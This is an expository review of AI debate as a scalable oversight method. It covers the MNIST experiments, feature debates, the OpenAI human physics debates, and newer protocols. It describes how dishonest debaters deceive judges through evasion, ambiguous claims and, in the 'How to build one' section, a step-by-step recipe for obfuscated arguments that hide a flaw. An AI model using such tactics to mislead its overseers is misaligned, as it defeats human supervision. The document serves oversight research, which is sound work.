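The honest debater won much less often when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and could adjust its claim as the debate went on. In this version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

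Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could see a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but could not reveal it to disprove the lie.

The experiment is weak evidence about refuting false statements, because the pixels were always genuine and a debater could mislead only by choosing which ones to reveal. Good replies were also easy to find, because the debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 trial continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so.

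### Misleading a judge with true facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled this kind of game mathematically and called it a feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater answers with a number and reveals one feature per round. After N rounds, the judge calculates the expected answer from the 2N revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins. The judge reasons correctly about each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

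Debaters in this model cannot lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it, so a debater would gain nothing by lying. This assumes that refuting a lie is easy, which Brandolini's law denies, so the model cannot settle whether lying is harder than refuting. It does show how far a debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false.

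The result depends sharply on the length of the debate. If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds always favours the truth, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble for debate. One kind is unfair to one side. Suppose a plan works only if ten conditions hold, all ten do hold, and the judge initially gives each an even chance. In a six-round debate, the honest debater can confirm only six of them, while the dishonest debater reveals irrelevant facts and says nothing about the other four. The judge still gives each of those four an even chance, and so gives a sound plan a one in 16 chance of working.

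On other questions, the judge stays uncertain until the end. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of conditions hold, the judge may know all but one of them and still have no idea of the answer. If the judge expects most conditions to fail, each new condition that holds can reverse a confident verdict.

Distracting evidence comes closest to Brandolini's complaint. A dishonest debater reveals one true fact that seems to rule out the correct answer, and the honest debater has to reveal several others to show that it doesn't. Suppose the traveller's airline has stopped selling tickets for her flight. This suggests a cancellation, and the honest debater needs four facts to answer it: the flight is full, the aircraft is ready, the crew is on duty and the airport has confirmed the departure. In the model, the question's designer can make the number of replies as large as they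 like, and a dishonest debater can use such distractions to stall until the debate ends.

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence on each side, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true). Each debater presents its strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. But a debate that ends too soon can still favour the wrong answer. Suppose the honest debater has four pieces of evidence with a strength of 2 each, and the dishonest debater has two with a strength of 3 each. The full evidence favours the truth by 8 to 6, but after two rounds the judge has heard 4 for the truth and 6 against it. Two more rounds correct this, because the honest debater presents its remaining evidence and the dishonest debater has nothing relevant to add.

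Kovařík and Carey also conclude that a debate is probably far from favouring the truth if changing the order of the speakers makes a big difference to the result. The MNIST results fit this. With six pixels and a liar who had to commit in advance, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without that commitment, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%.

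The model's debaters can reveal individual features but cannot make broader claims that commit them to something, so the model leaves out a major reason to expect short debates. If the question were how many of 64 numbers were prime, and the judge had no idea which ones were, such a debate might need 64 rounds. Alice and Bob needed only six halvings because Alice had to state a total for each half and stand by it. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such commitments are critical to the success of debate. Their bad cases therefore count most against debates where a speaker can list facts without committing to a broader claim about them.

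### Doubts in the original proposal

Much of the 2018 paper is about how debate could fail. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. If a dishonest debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the honest debater may have to argue from premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge. They did not know whether people were good enough judges to begin with.

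The judge may also not understand the subject of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729, and the other defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one inference whose logic the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether a debater could make a statement that looked logical but contained a flaw its opponent would miss. In a debate of 100 statements, a judge might understand any three in a row and still lose track of the whole argument.

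They also doubted that every sound judgement breaks down into parts that a judge can check one at a time. When evidence combines by simple addition, one debater can summarise it and the other can challenge any item in the summary. But people often combine evidence in ways they cannot explain, and then challenging a single item may not lead to the right answer.

Debating a question may require a more capable model than answering it. If so, systems trained by debate would be weaker than others, and developers would have less reason to use the method. A debater that expects to lose also has a reason to gamble. It might look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or try a lie that has a small chance of working.

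Some questions will be too hard to settle in any debate of reasonable length. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that such a question cannot be resolved. For example, if a Go player can put off defeat for more than 100 moves, a debater can show that 100 moves are not enough to settle who wins. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless, but they might not notice if a debater who should have admitted ignorance instead gave a confident answer that its opponent could not defeat.

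## The case that a known falsehood can be too costly to pin down

Bob could beat Alice at counting primes because he always knew which half of the range she had miscounted. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half contained the error each time the range was halved. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI ran into this problem when they tested debate with people, and it was the only one they could not fix by changing the rules.

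### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments from the second half of 2019. People who knew a lot of physics played the debaters, standing in for highly capable AI systems, and judges who knew much less had to pick the right answer. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In a typical one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

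The team wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They dropped a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain the behavior that videos clearly showed. A debater could only have appealed to the footage, and the team wanted to test reasoning.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers rushed through the transcripts. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a very smart and motivated judge spent about an hour on one. The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Barnes and colleagues set it that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge.

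### Tricks that new rules could stop

Dishonest debaters were often evasive. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a different question to take control of the conversation. The team responded with a more rigid format. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to some of the opponent's. The next round deals with only one of the disputed claims. The debate narrows until the judge has a small, specific point to decide, and whoever wins that point wins the debate.

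Short claims can easily be ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest one could say "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does sink lower. If the honest debater instead denied that water would spill, the dishonest one could say "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together.

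The remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the system running the debate can save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to suit its defense. In debates between people, the nearest substitute was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

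A year later, Barnes and Christiano listed further repairs in *Debate update*. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were all correct but left a misleading overall impression. The new rules added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything both sides had just said, so an honest debater could dispute the impression itself. Another trick was to keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. Debaters therefore had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and win them all back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to search a sound argument just loses them.

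Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that a debater scores highest, on average, by stating its real confidence. The rule they replaced simply rewarded whichever debater sounded surer about what turned out to be true. Under that rule, if a claim had a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who put it at 99.99% would beat an honest one 98% of the time.

The payment rule works only if the honest debater knows where to attack, and so does narrowing the debate to one disputed claim.

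### Arguments that neither debater can fault

An early sign of trouble came when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, the judge was to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw.

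By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often create this situation deliberately. They called the result an obfuscated argument, and it has these features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that checking steps at random, or working through it in any other simple way, is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
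- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

These features would do little harm if the judge could tell sound arguments from flawed ones of the same length. A debater with a sound argument might persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw by now. The problem arises when that claim is false, or when the debater can't convince the judge that it's true.

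Barnes and Christiano wrote obfuscated arguments for physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument branched into subclaims, which branched again, and at the early branches nobody could tell which subclaim contained the mistake. They believed they could do the same for every physics question they had been studying. Irving had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take more computation than the debaters have. The new finding was that people could exploit this limit in ordinary language, with arguments that resembled honest ones.

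### How to build one

A dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it helps support the answer. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, it has probably collected enough plausible false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend, without ever having to find out which assumptions are false.

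Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true.

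Alice can defend each of these claims in the same way, using a new 50–50 statement each time. There are then four claims, and only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of the claims is false, but the chance that it is any particular claim is just under 0.1%.

The method also works for counting. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the exact number of primes in a huge range, but can count exactly only within small ranges and have to estimate the counts for ranges of intermediate size. Alice claims a total that is 4 too high. Each time the range is halved, she uses her estimates to give a count for each half, and spreads the excess evenly between them. Bob has only the same estimates, so he has to guess which half to dispute. After ten halvings there are 1,024 small ranges, and if the estimates are good,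 only about four have a wrong count. Bob has roughly a 0.4% chance of ending at one of those. Otherwise he ends at a range where Alice's count is right, and he loses.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the number itself. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater, Bob, says it does. He runs a test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

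Alice says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She considers only the numbers up to its square root, because the smaller factor must be in that range. She picks a number X in the range and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none from X upward. If she chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, Bob knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would mean that he could factor RSA-2048.

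Alice can give the same reply to Bob's proof, saying that it contains a mistake somewhere but she doesn't know where. If the judge follows either argument down to a single step, one debater says the step is certainly right, and the other says it is probably right but might not be. Every step of Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step of Alice's. The judge would find one of her false steps only by coming across the factor by chance.

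Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If Alice can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is sound, while Bob's failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. Barnes later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the proof would also not be very long. She and Christiano use the example only to show the structure of the problem. They worry more about cases where the difference in difficulty is less obvious, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

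### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one step is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance.

A judge learns almost nothing from ten successful checks. All ten will succeed if the argument is sound, but all ten will also succeed 99% of the time if it has one flaw. If the judge initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, the checks should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%.

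Confidence in each step doesn't help much either. If the judge trusts every step at 99.9%, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The calculation is the same for honest and dishonest arguments, so an honest debater with 1,000 correct steps would lose to an opponent who only remarks that such a long argument probably contains a mistake. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, the judge would have to trust each step at about 99.99%.

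Arguments with many flaws are much easier to catch. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish an argument only if random checking would expose a bad one. The argument must either be short enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

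### Why the judge can't tell them apart

Honest debaters sometimes have to give arguments that don't match how they reached their answers, so looking for such a mismatch isn't a reliable way to detect obfuscation. For example, a physicist may solve a problem using an instinct about which approach will be simplest, but a judge who doesn't share that instinct needs to see every step the physicist skipped.

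Length is no more reliable as a sign. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each argument had around 30 parts before they had expanded half of it. An error in any of many parts could have undermined the whole argument. The two sides differed only slightly in their confidence on individual points, and the largest gap was between nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

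The honest debater could also ask the judge to decide whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Experts may well have a sense of this. Barnes said in the interview that an argument about mechanics could look fishy to her because arguments from energy are generally simpler. But she knew that from solving many problems and had no short proof to show a judge. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looked like, and a typical judge is in that position on every question.

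If the judge rejected every long argument that neither debater could check, obfuscated arguments would fail, but honest debaters would also lose whenever the only available argument was long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) accepts this drawback in its protocol for arguments that small errors could overturn. If the judge instead accepted whatever the opponent couldn't refute, the dishonest debater would win. Even a draw would suit a dishonest debater, and Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way to force one. A training method that ended most debates in draws would not teach either debater to be honest.

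### What limited debaters can settle

The 2018 PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computation. With such debaters, adding cross-examination would let a judge settle even questions in NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real systems, with limited computation but clever internal shortcuts, could still navigate an enormous argument and show the judge the parts that mattered.

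They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and can make random choices. A question is in MA if some proof convinces Arthur at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is "yes", and no proof convinces him more than a third of the time when the answer is "no". MA includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, and most complexity theorists expect it to be much smaller than PSPACE.

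The limit exists because a debater with polynomial time can write or read only an argument of polynomial length, so it can't reliably find one flaw in an argument that is exponentially longer. If the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, the honest debater can read it and quote the faulty passage. A reader of the 2020 post suggested running debates this way, and the reply was that it works but goes no further than the complexity class MA. If there is enough computation to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could also read both arguments in full, and the elaborate debate rules would be unnecessary.

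Debate could still help with arguments much too long for a person to read unaided. But Barnes and Christiano think those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. They also think many important decisions have no justification small enough, or robust enough, to check this way.

They give the example of a human expert, who can often be rightly 90% confident in an answer. Much more rarely can the expert write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can verify step by step and that justifies the same confidence. The expert's own reasons are short because they use sophisticated concepts, which the expert trusts partly from experience. A language model has the same difficulty with rules of thumb learned from its training data. In principle, it could defend one by stating how often the rule succeeded in each half of the data, and its opponent could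 dispute one of the halves. But as Barnes told Filan, a model has no record of which examples supported the rule, so neither debater could make these arguments.

### How this differs from Brandolini's law

An honest debater can answer a Gish Gallop by attacking one false claim and ignoring the rest. That doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, because nearly all of its claims are true. The honest debater needs only one flaw, but may have to examine a thousand steps to find it. Once found, the flaw may be easy to show to the judge.

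Having the same model play both sides doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can't find the flaw either, so an opponent that knows everything she knows is no better off. For the same reason, Bob would learn little about the flaw from seeing her activations. They might show that she knows her conclusion is false, but he knows that already.

Alice knows her conclusion is false, so she is lying about it, but she resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter in not caring whether each subclaim is true.

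In the formal-logic version, producing the argument also takes much less work than searching it. Because the debate follows only one path, Alice makes just two claims per round, or 20 in ten rounds, while Bob would need to examine all 1,024 to be certain of finding the false one. Ten more rounds would take Alice another 20 claims and cut Bob's chance of guessing correctly from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. This asymmetry is far larger than Brandolini's factor of ten, but it assumes that Alice can always think of another suitable 50–50 statement. In physics that takes skill, and nobody has measured how long it takes to write a convincing obfuscated argument.

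Brandolini's law describes the burden on people who correct falsehoods. In debate, the burden also falls on people who defend true claims with long arguments, because an opponent can dismiss a sound argument in one sentence by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere. This objection names no particular step, so the honest debater can't refute it by showing that one step is correct.

### Reasons to doubt that the problem is so serious

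The evidence from the physics debates is informal. In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. They had written several of these arguments and, after looking them over, judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes didn't think the work should necessarily convince anyone else, but she was pessimistic herself and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

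A more hopeful reply, from January 2021, is that the physics puzzles were a harsh test because they were designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse even people with doctorates in physics. People who can solve such a puzzle one way often can't evaluate a different solution. Debaters who understood the subject thoroughly might find the flaws, and an expert might need only a few weeks of practice on everyday physics. This is plausible for the iceberg arguments, which have dozens of steps. It is less convincing for the formal-logic version, where the difficulty comes from statements whose truth neither side knows. Debaters could also practise hiding flaws.

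The same reply recommends letting debaters make predictions that someone can test. According to the reply, people argued for thousands of years but learned little outside mathematics until they began checking their arguments against experiments. A test could spare the honest debater from having to find the flaw. If the dishonest debater gives an elaborate argument that melting ice will make a tub overflow, the judge can melt some ice in a tub and see that the conclusion is false, even if nobody finds the wrong step. Tests help less when the result would take years to arrive, or when the question is whether a plan is too dangerous to try.

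People also disagree about how much debate has to achieve. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that could draw out everything a model knows. Optimists think this is unrealistic, since even cooperative people can't put all their knowledge into words, and that debate would be valuable if it made some of a model's knowledge reliably available. Everyone already knew that debate would fail on some problems, such as breaking codes, so the important question is how many important problems are like those. To prevent disasters, a debate might only need to catch plans with catastrophic results, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

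Barnes and Christiano aimed for the more ambitious goal because they were worried about a model that recommends a plan while knowing that people would object to its consequences. A supervisor who knows everything the model knows can foresee those consequences too. A method that gives the supervisor only part of the model's knowledge is enough if that part includes the consequences. It would fail if the model understood the danger through learned intuitions and could defend the plan with a long argument that its opponent could not fault.

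### Tests with language models

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess, and calls ways around this an active area of research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols, although newer protocols avoid them for some kinds of problem.

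No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often obfuscated arguments appear in debates between language models, or how often they win. In the nearest one, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to debate questions about long reading passages. They used a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and another estimates the probability that each is true. Neither model learned its role well. The estimating model's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the other model's behaviour hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

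Guan and Hou blame the failed training on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and say that small scale was not the only cause. Their experiments can't establish this, because the models had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and they trained the largest for only 120 iterations. The debates were also too shallow for the long chains of dependent subclaims where obfuscation would be most likely. Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and the training failed even when neither model was trying to obfuscate. They suggest waiting until models can learn the basic game, then testing them on deep arguments with hidden flaws and recording how often the debaters expose those flaws.

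## Whether new rules can make a flaw affordable to find

Alice can argue that RSA-2048 is prime by listing ranges of numbers and claiming that none contains a factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to factor RSA-2048. If different rules could keep Bob's work in proportion to Alice's, obfuscated arguments would be a problem with the old rules rather than a limit on debate itself. Theorists have proposed two sets of rules for this. One makes Alice write out all her reasoning, and the other lets Bob say how likely a flaw is without saying where it is.

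In this section, Alice is whoever proposes an answer and Bob is whoever examines it. Either of them may be the honest debater.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) begins with a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But paying lawyers to read in full every contract the model produces in training would be far too expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want a person to read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

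Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes a transcript of all the reasoning behind her answer. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step. If it is correct, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

Suppose the reasoning takes T steps. An honest Alice has to carry it out once. An honest Bob has to do the same and compare his version with hers. The first place where they differ must be a wrong step, because everything before it agrees. Each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, where the logarithm accounts for the extra work of keeping track of their place. The judge checks only one step, even if the reasoning has a million, and consults a person at most once.

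An obfuscated argument can't succeed under this protocol because Bob can check every line Alice writes. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, whereas it might have needed an exponential number in the 2018 theorem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. The theorem is narrower, since it limits the honest debater's work but sets no minimum for the liar's. Still, the two amounts of work are roughly proportional. If Alice makes up a transcript without doing any work, Bob will soon reach an error. To keep him reading until the end, she has to get nearly everything before the error right, which takes her about as long as it takes him.

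They also give a version without a long transcript, in which Alice and Bob narrow the dispute by repeated halving, as in the primes example. The judge has to check the state of the computation that Alice gives at each halfway point, so this version keeps the judge's work small only when the computation needs little memory.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle. A typical question might be whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

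Everyone in the debate can consult the oracle, but only the judge's questions go to an actual person. Alice and Bob predict the answers from what they have learned about how people judge. They may need to predict thousands of answers in one debate, while the developers pay a person for only one. After training, Alice and Bob still debate each question, but no person takes part, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

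Complexity theorists already had methods that let a weak verifier check a single powerful system. Those methods need an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and the main theorems behind them fail when a computation can query a black box, or oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this limitation by adding an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single system and extends the older methods to some computations that query an oracle.

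Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two generous assumptions about the oracle in their model. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which they say may give AI systems too much credit. They also assume that the human answer is correct, and leave open whether debate could still work if people were wrong about some of the questions.

### When people would disagree

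People often give different answers to the same question. In one example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system must find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Reasonable people may disagree about which flaws are clear.

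In this version, Alice predicts a probability instead of a yes or no. She might say that a person has a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw in a particular study. The protocol then marks the study as flawed with 75% probability, and the review continues from there. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

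This also addresses a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, which was that a dishonest Alice could report that a coin landed heads 100 times in a row. She can no longer choose the outcomes, because each random number is now the fractional part of the sum of two numbers, one from a separate copy of each debater. The result is random if either debater picks its number at random.

Small errors can still add up. If each of T probabilities is wrong by only 1/T, the final answer can change completely. The theorem therefore adds a Lipschitz condition, which requires a number K such that changing each human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. The smaller K is, the less the conclusion depends on getting each judgement exactly right.

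The number of human ratings the judge needs grows with K². In a computation with T steps, K can be as large as about T, and settling one dispute would then take more ratings than checking every step once. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The number of ratings can be very large even if it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, and a version they checked by computer uses different ones. The protocol also guarantees the honest debater only a three-in-five chance of winning, so the judge would have to run the debate several times and go with the majority.

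The researcher could also ask only whether caffeine helps, and let Alice write the plan, justify it and carry it out. Bob could object to any step. This extends the result to problems where finding a solution is much harder than checking one. In Barnes and Christiano's terms, the result then covers the class MA with human judgement added, provided the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors. They had expected that class to be the limit of what a judge could trust when both debaters have limited computation.

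### Arguments that are too long to write out

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, even though nobody will read it all. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, this means that a system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

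*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post about the same research, explains why this can be impossible. When a model answers quickly using a learned rule of thumb, a version of the computation that a person could check might have to go through much of the model's training data. In theory, every computation should have a human-checkable version whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of the original number. But even squaring the number of steps can make that version impractical, since a million steps would become a trillion.

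An obvious remedy is recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that an AI system can judge but a person can't, and explaining each one to a person would take 1,000 smaller steps. The full explanation would have a million steps. Instead, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice writes the 1,000 smaller steps that explain it. Bob then picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

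This works only if Bob picks the right step at the first level. The post models this problem with a second oracle, which represents the AI systems' knowledge and can answer "I don't know". A dishonest Alice can build her argument from 1,000 questions that neither debater can answer, and claim an answer to each. If only one of her answers is false, Bob can't tell which one to pick. To be sure of catching her, he would have to expand all 1,000, which would take the million steps that recursion was meant to avoid. So a two-level debate is still open to obfuscated arguments.

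The post also considers a way for Bob to test whether Alice is bluffing. When she claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048, he can multiply two primes of his choice and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. Since he knows the factors, he can catch the copy pretending to know if it claims that a range contains no factor when it does.

Bob would need to be able to make such test questions without the copy being able to tell them from real ones. This isn't always possible, because for some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, nobody knows an efficient way to make a realistic puzzle along with its solution. A reader pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the test question was about as hard as the real one, and that the researchers didn't know how to define "about as hard" usefully. The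 reply also included a promise of a different protocol with better properties.

A reply to another reader suggests a simpler test for milder cases. In one such case, Alice is asked for the best available option and gives the best one she has found, but suspects that more work would turn up a better one. The developers could give Bob more computing power and see whether the verdict changes. That wouldn't help with factoring, where a lot of extra work usually finds nothing.

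### Probabilities instead of a location

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. He doesn't have to choose which one to attack. Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the result matches her answer.
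2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
4. The protocol uses those probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, then works out whether the original claim would follow. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
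5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. When the debate reaches a claim small enough for the judge, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

In each round, Alice's reward is a × (z − p), multiplied by a weight, and Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Later rounds have larger weights, and the judge's ruling has the largest.

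Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One range contains the smaller factor, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to choose a range, with a one in ten chance of being right.

Under the new rules, Bob gives Alice's original claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his 0%, because Alice's claim fails whichever subclaim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. The assumption here is that the judge can rule on that subclaim directly.

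| Subclaim that Alice picks | Chance | If she says "too low" | If she says "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 in 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| False | 1 in 10 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

On average, Alice gains nothing. She also misses the opening reward, because a draw at 0% never comes out as "yes". She would have received that reward by admitting that the number isn't prime. Bob has therefore made lying worse for her than telling the truth, without knowing where the flaw is.

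Bob's estimates have to be consistent with each other. If he had treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all ten being true would have been about 35%. That would have contradicted his 0% estimate, and Alice could have gained from the difference. If the debate then split each range into ten more, Bob would give each of the smaller subclaims a 99% chance of being true.

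If Alice knew which range contained the factor, she could pick that range, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9. But then her argument wouldn't be obfuscated, and Bob could use the same knowledge to give better estimates.

### Whether Bob can afford good estimates

Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth. The proof in *Prover-Estimator Debate* constructs such a Bob step by step. It starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, then looks for a test Alice could use to tell his estimates from the true answers. If it finds one, it adjusts the estimates to pass that test and searches again. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. The finished Bob consists of a limited number of calls to Alice, so running him takes a multiple of the compute she needs.

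Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that an efficient Bob exists but doesn't show how to find him. Training would have to find him, and it did not do so in Guan and Hou's experiments with small models.

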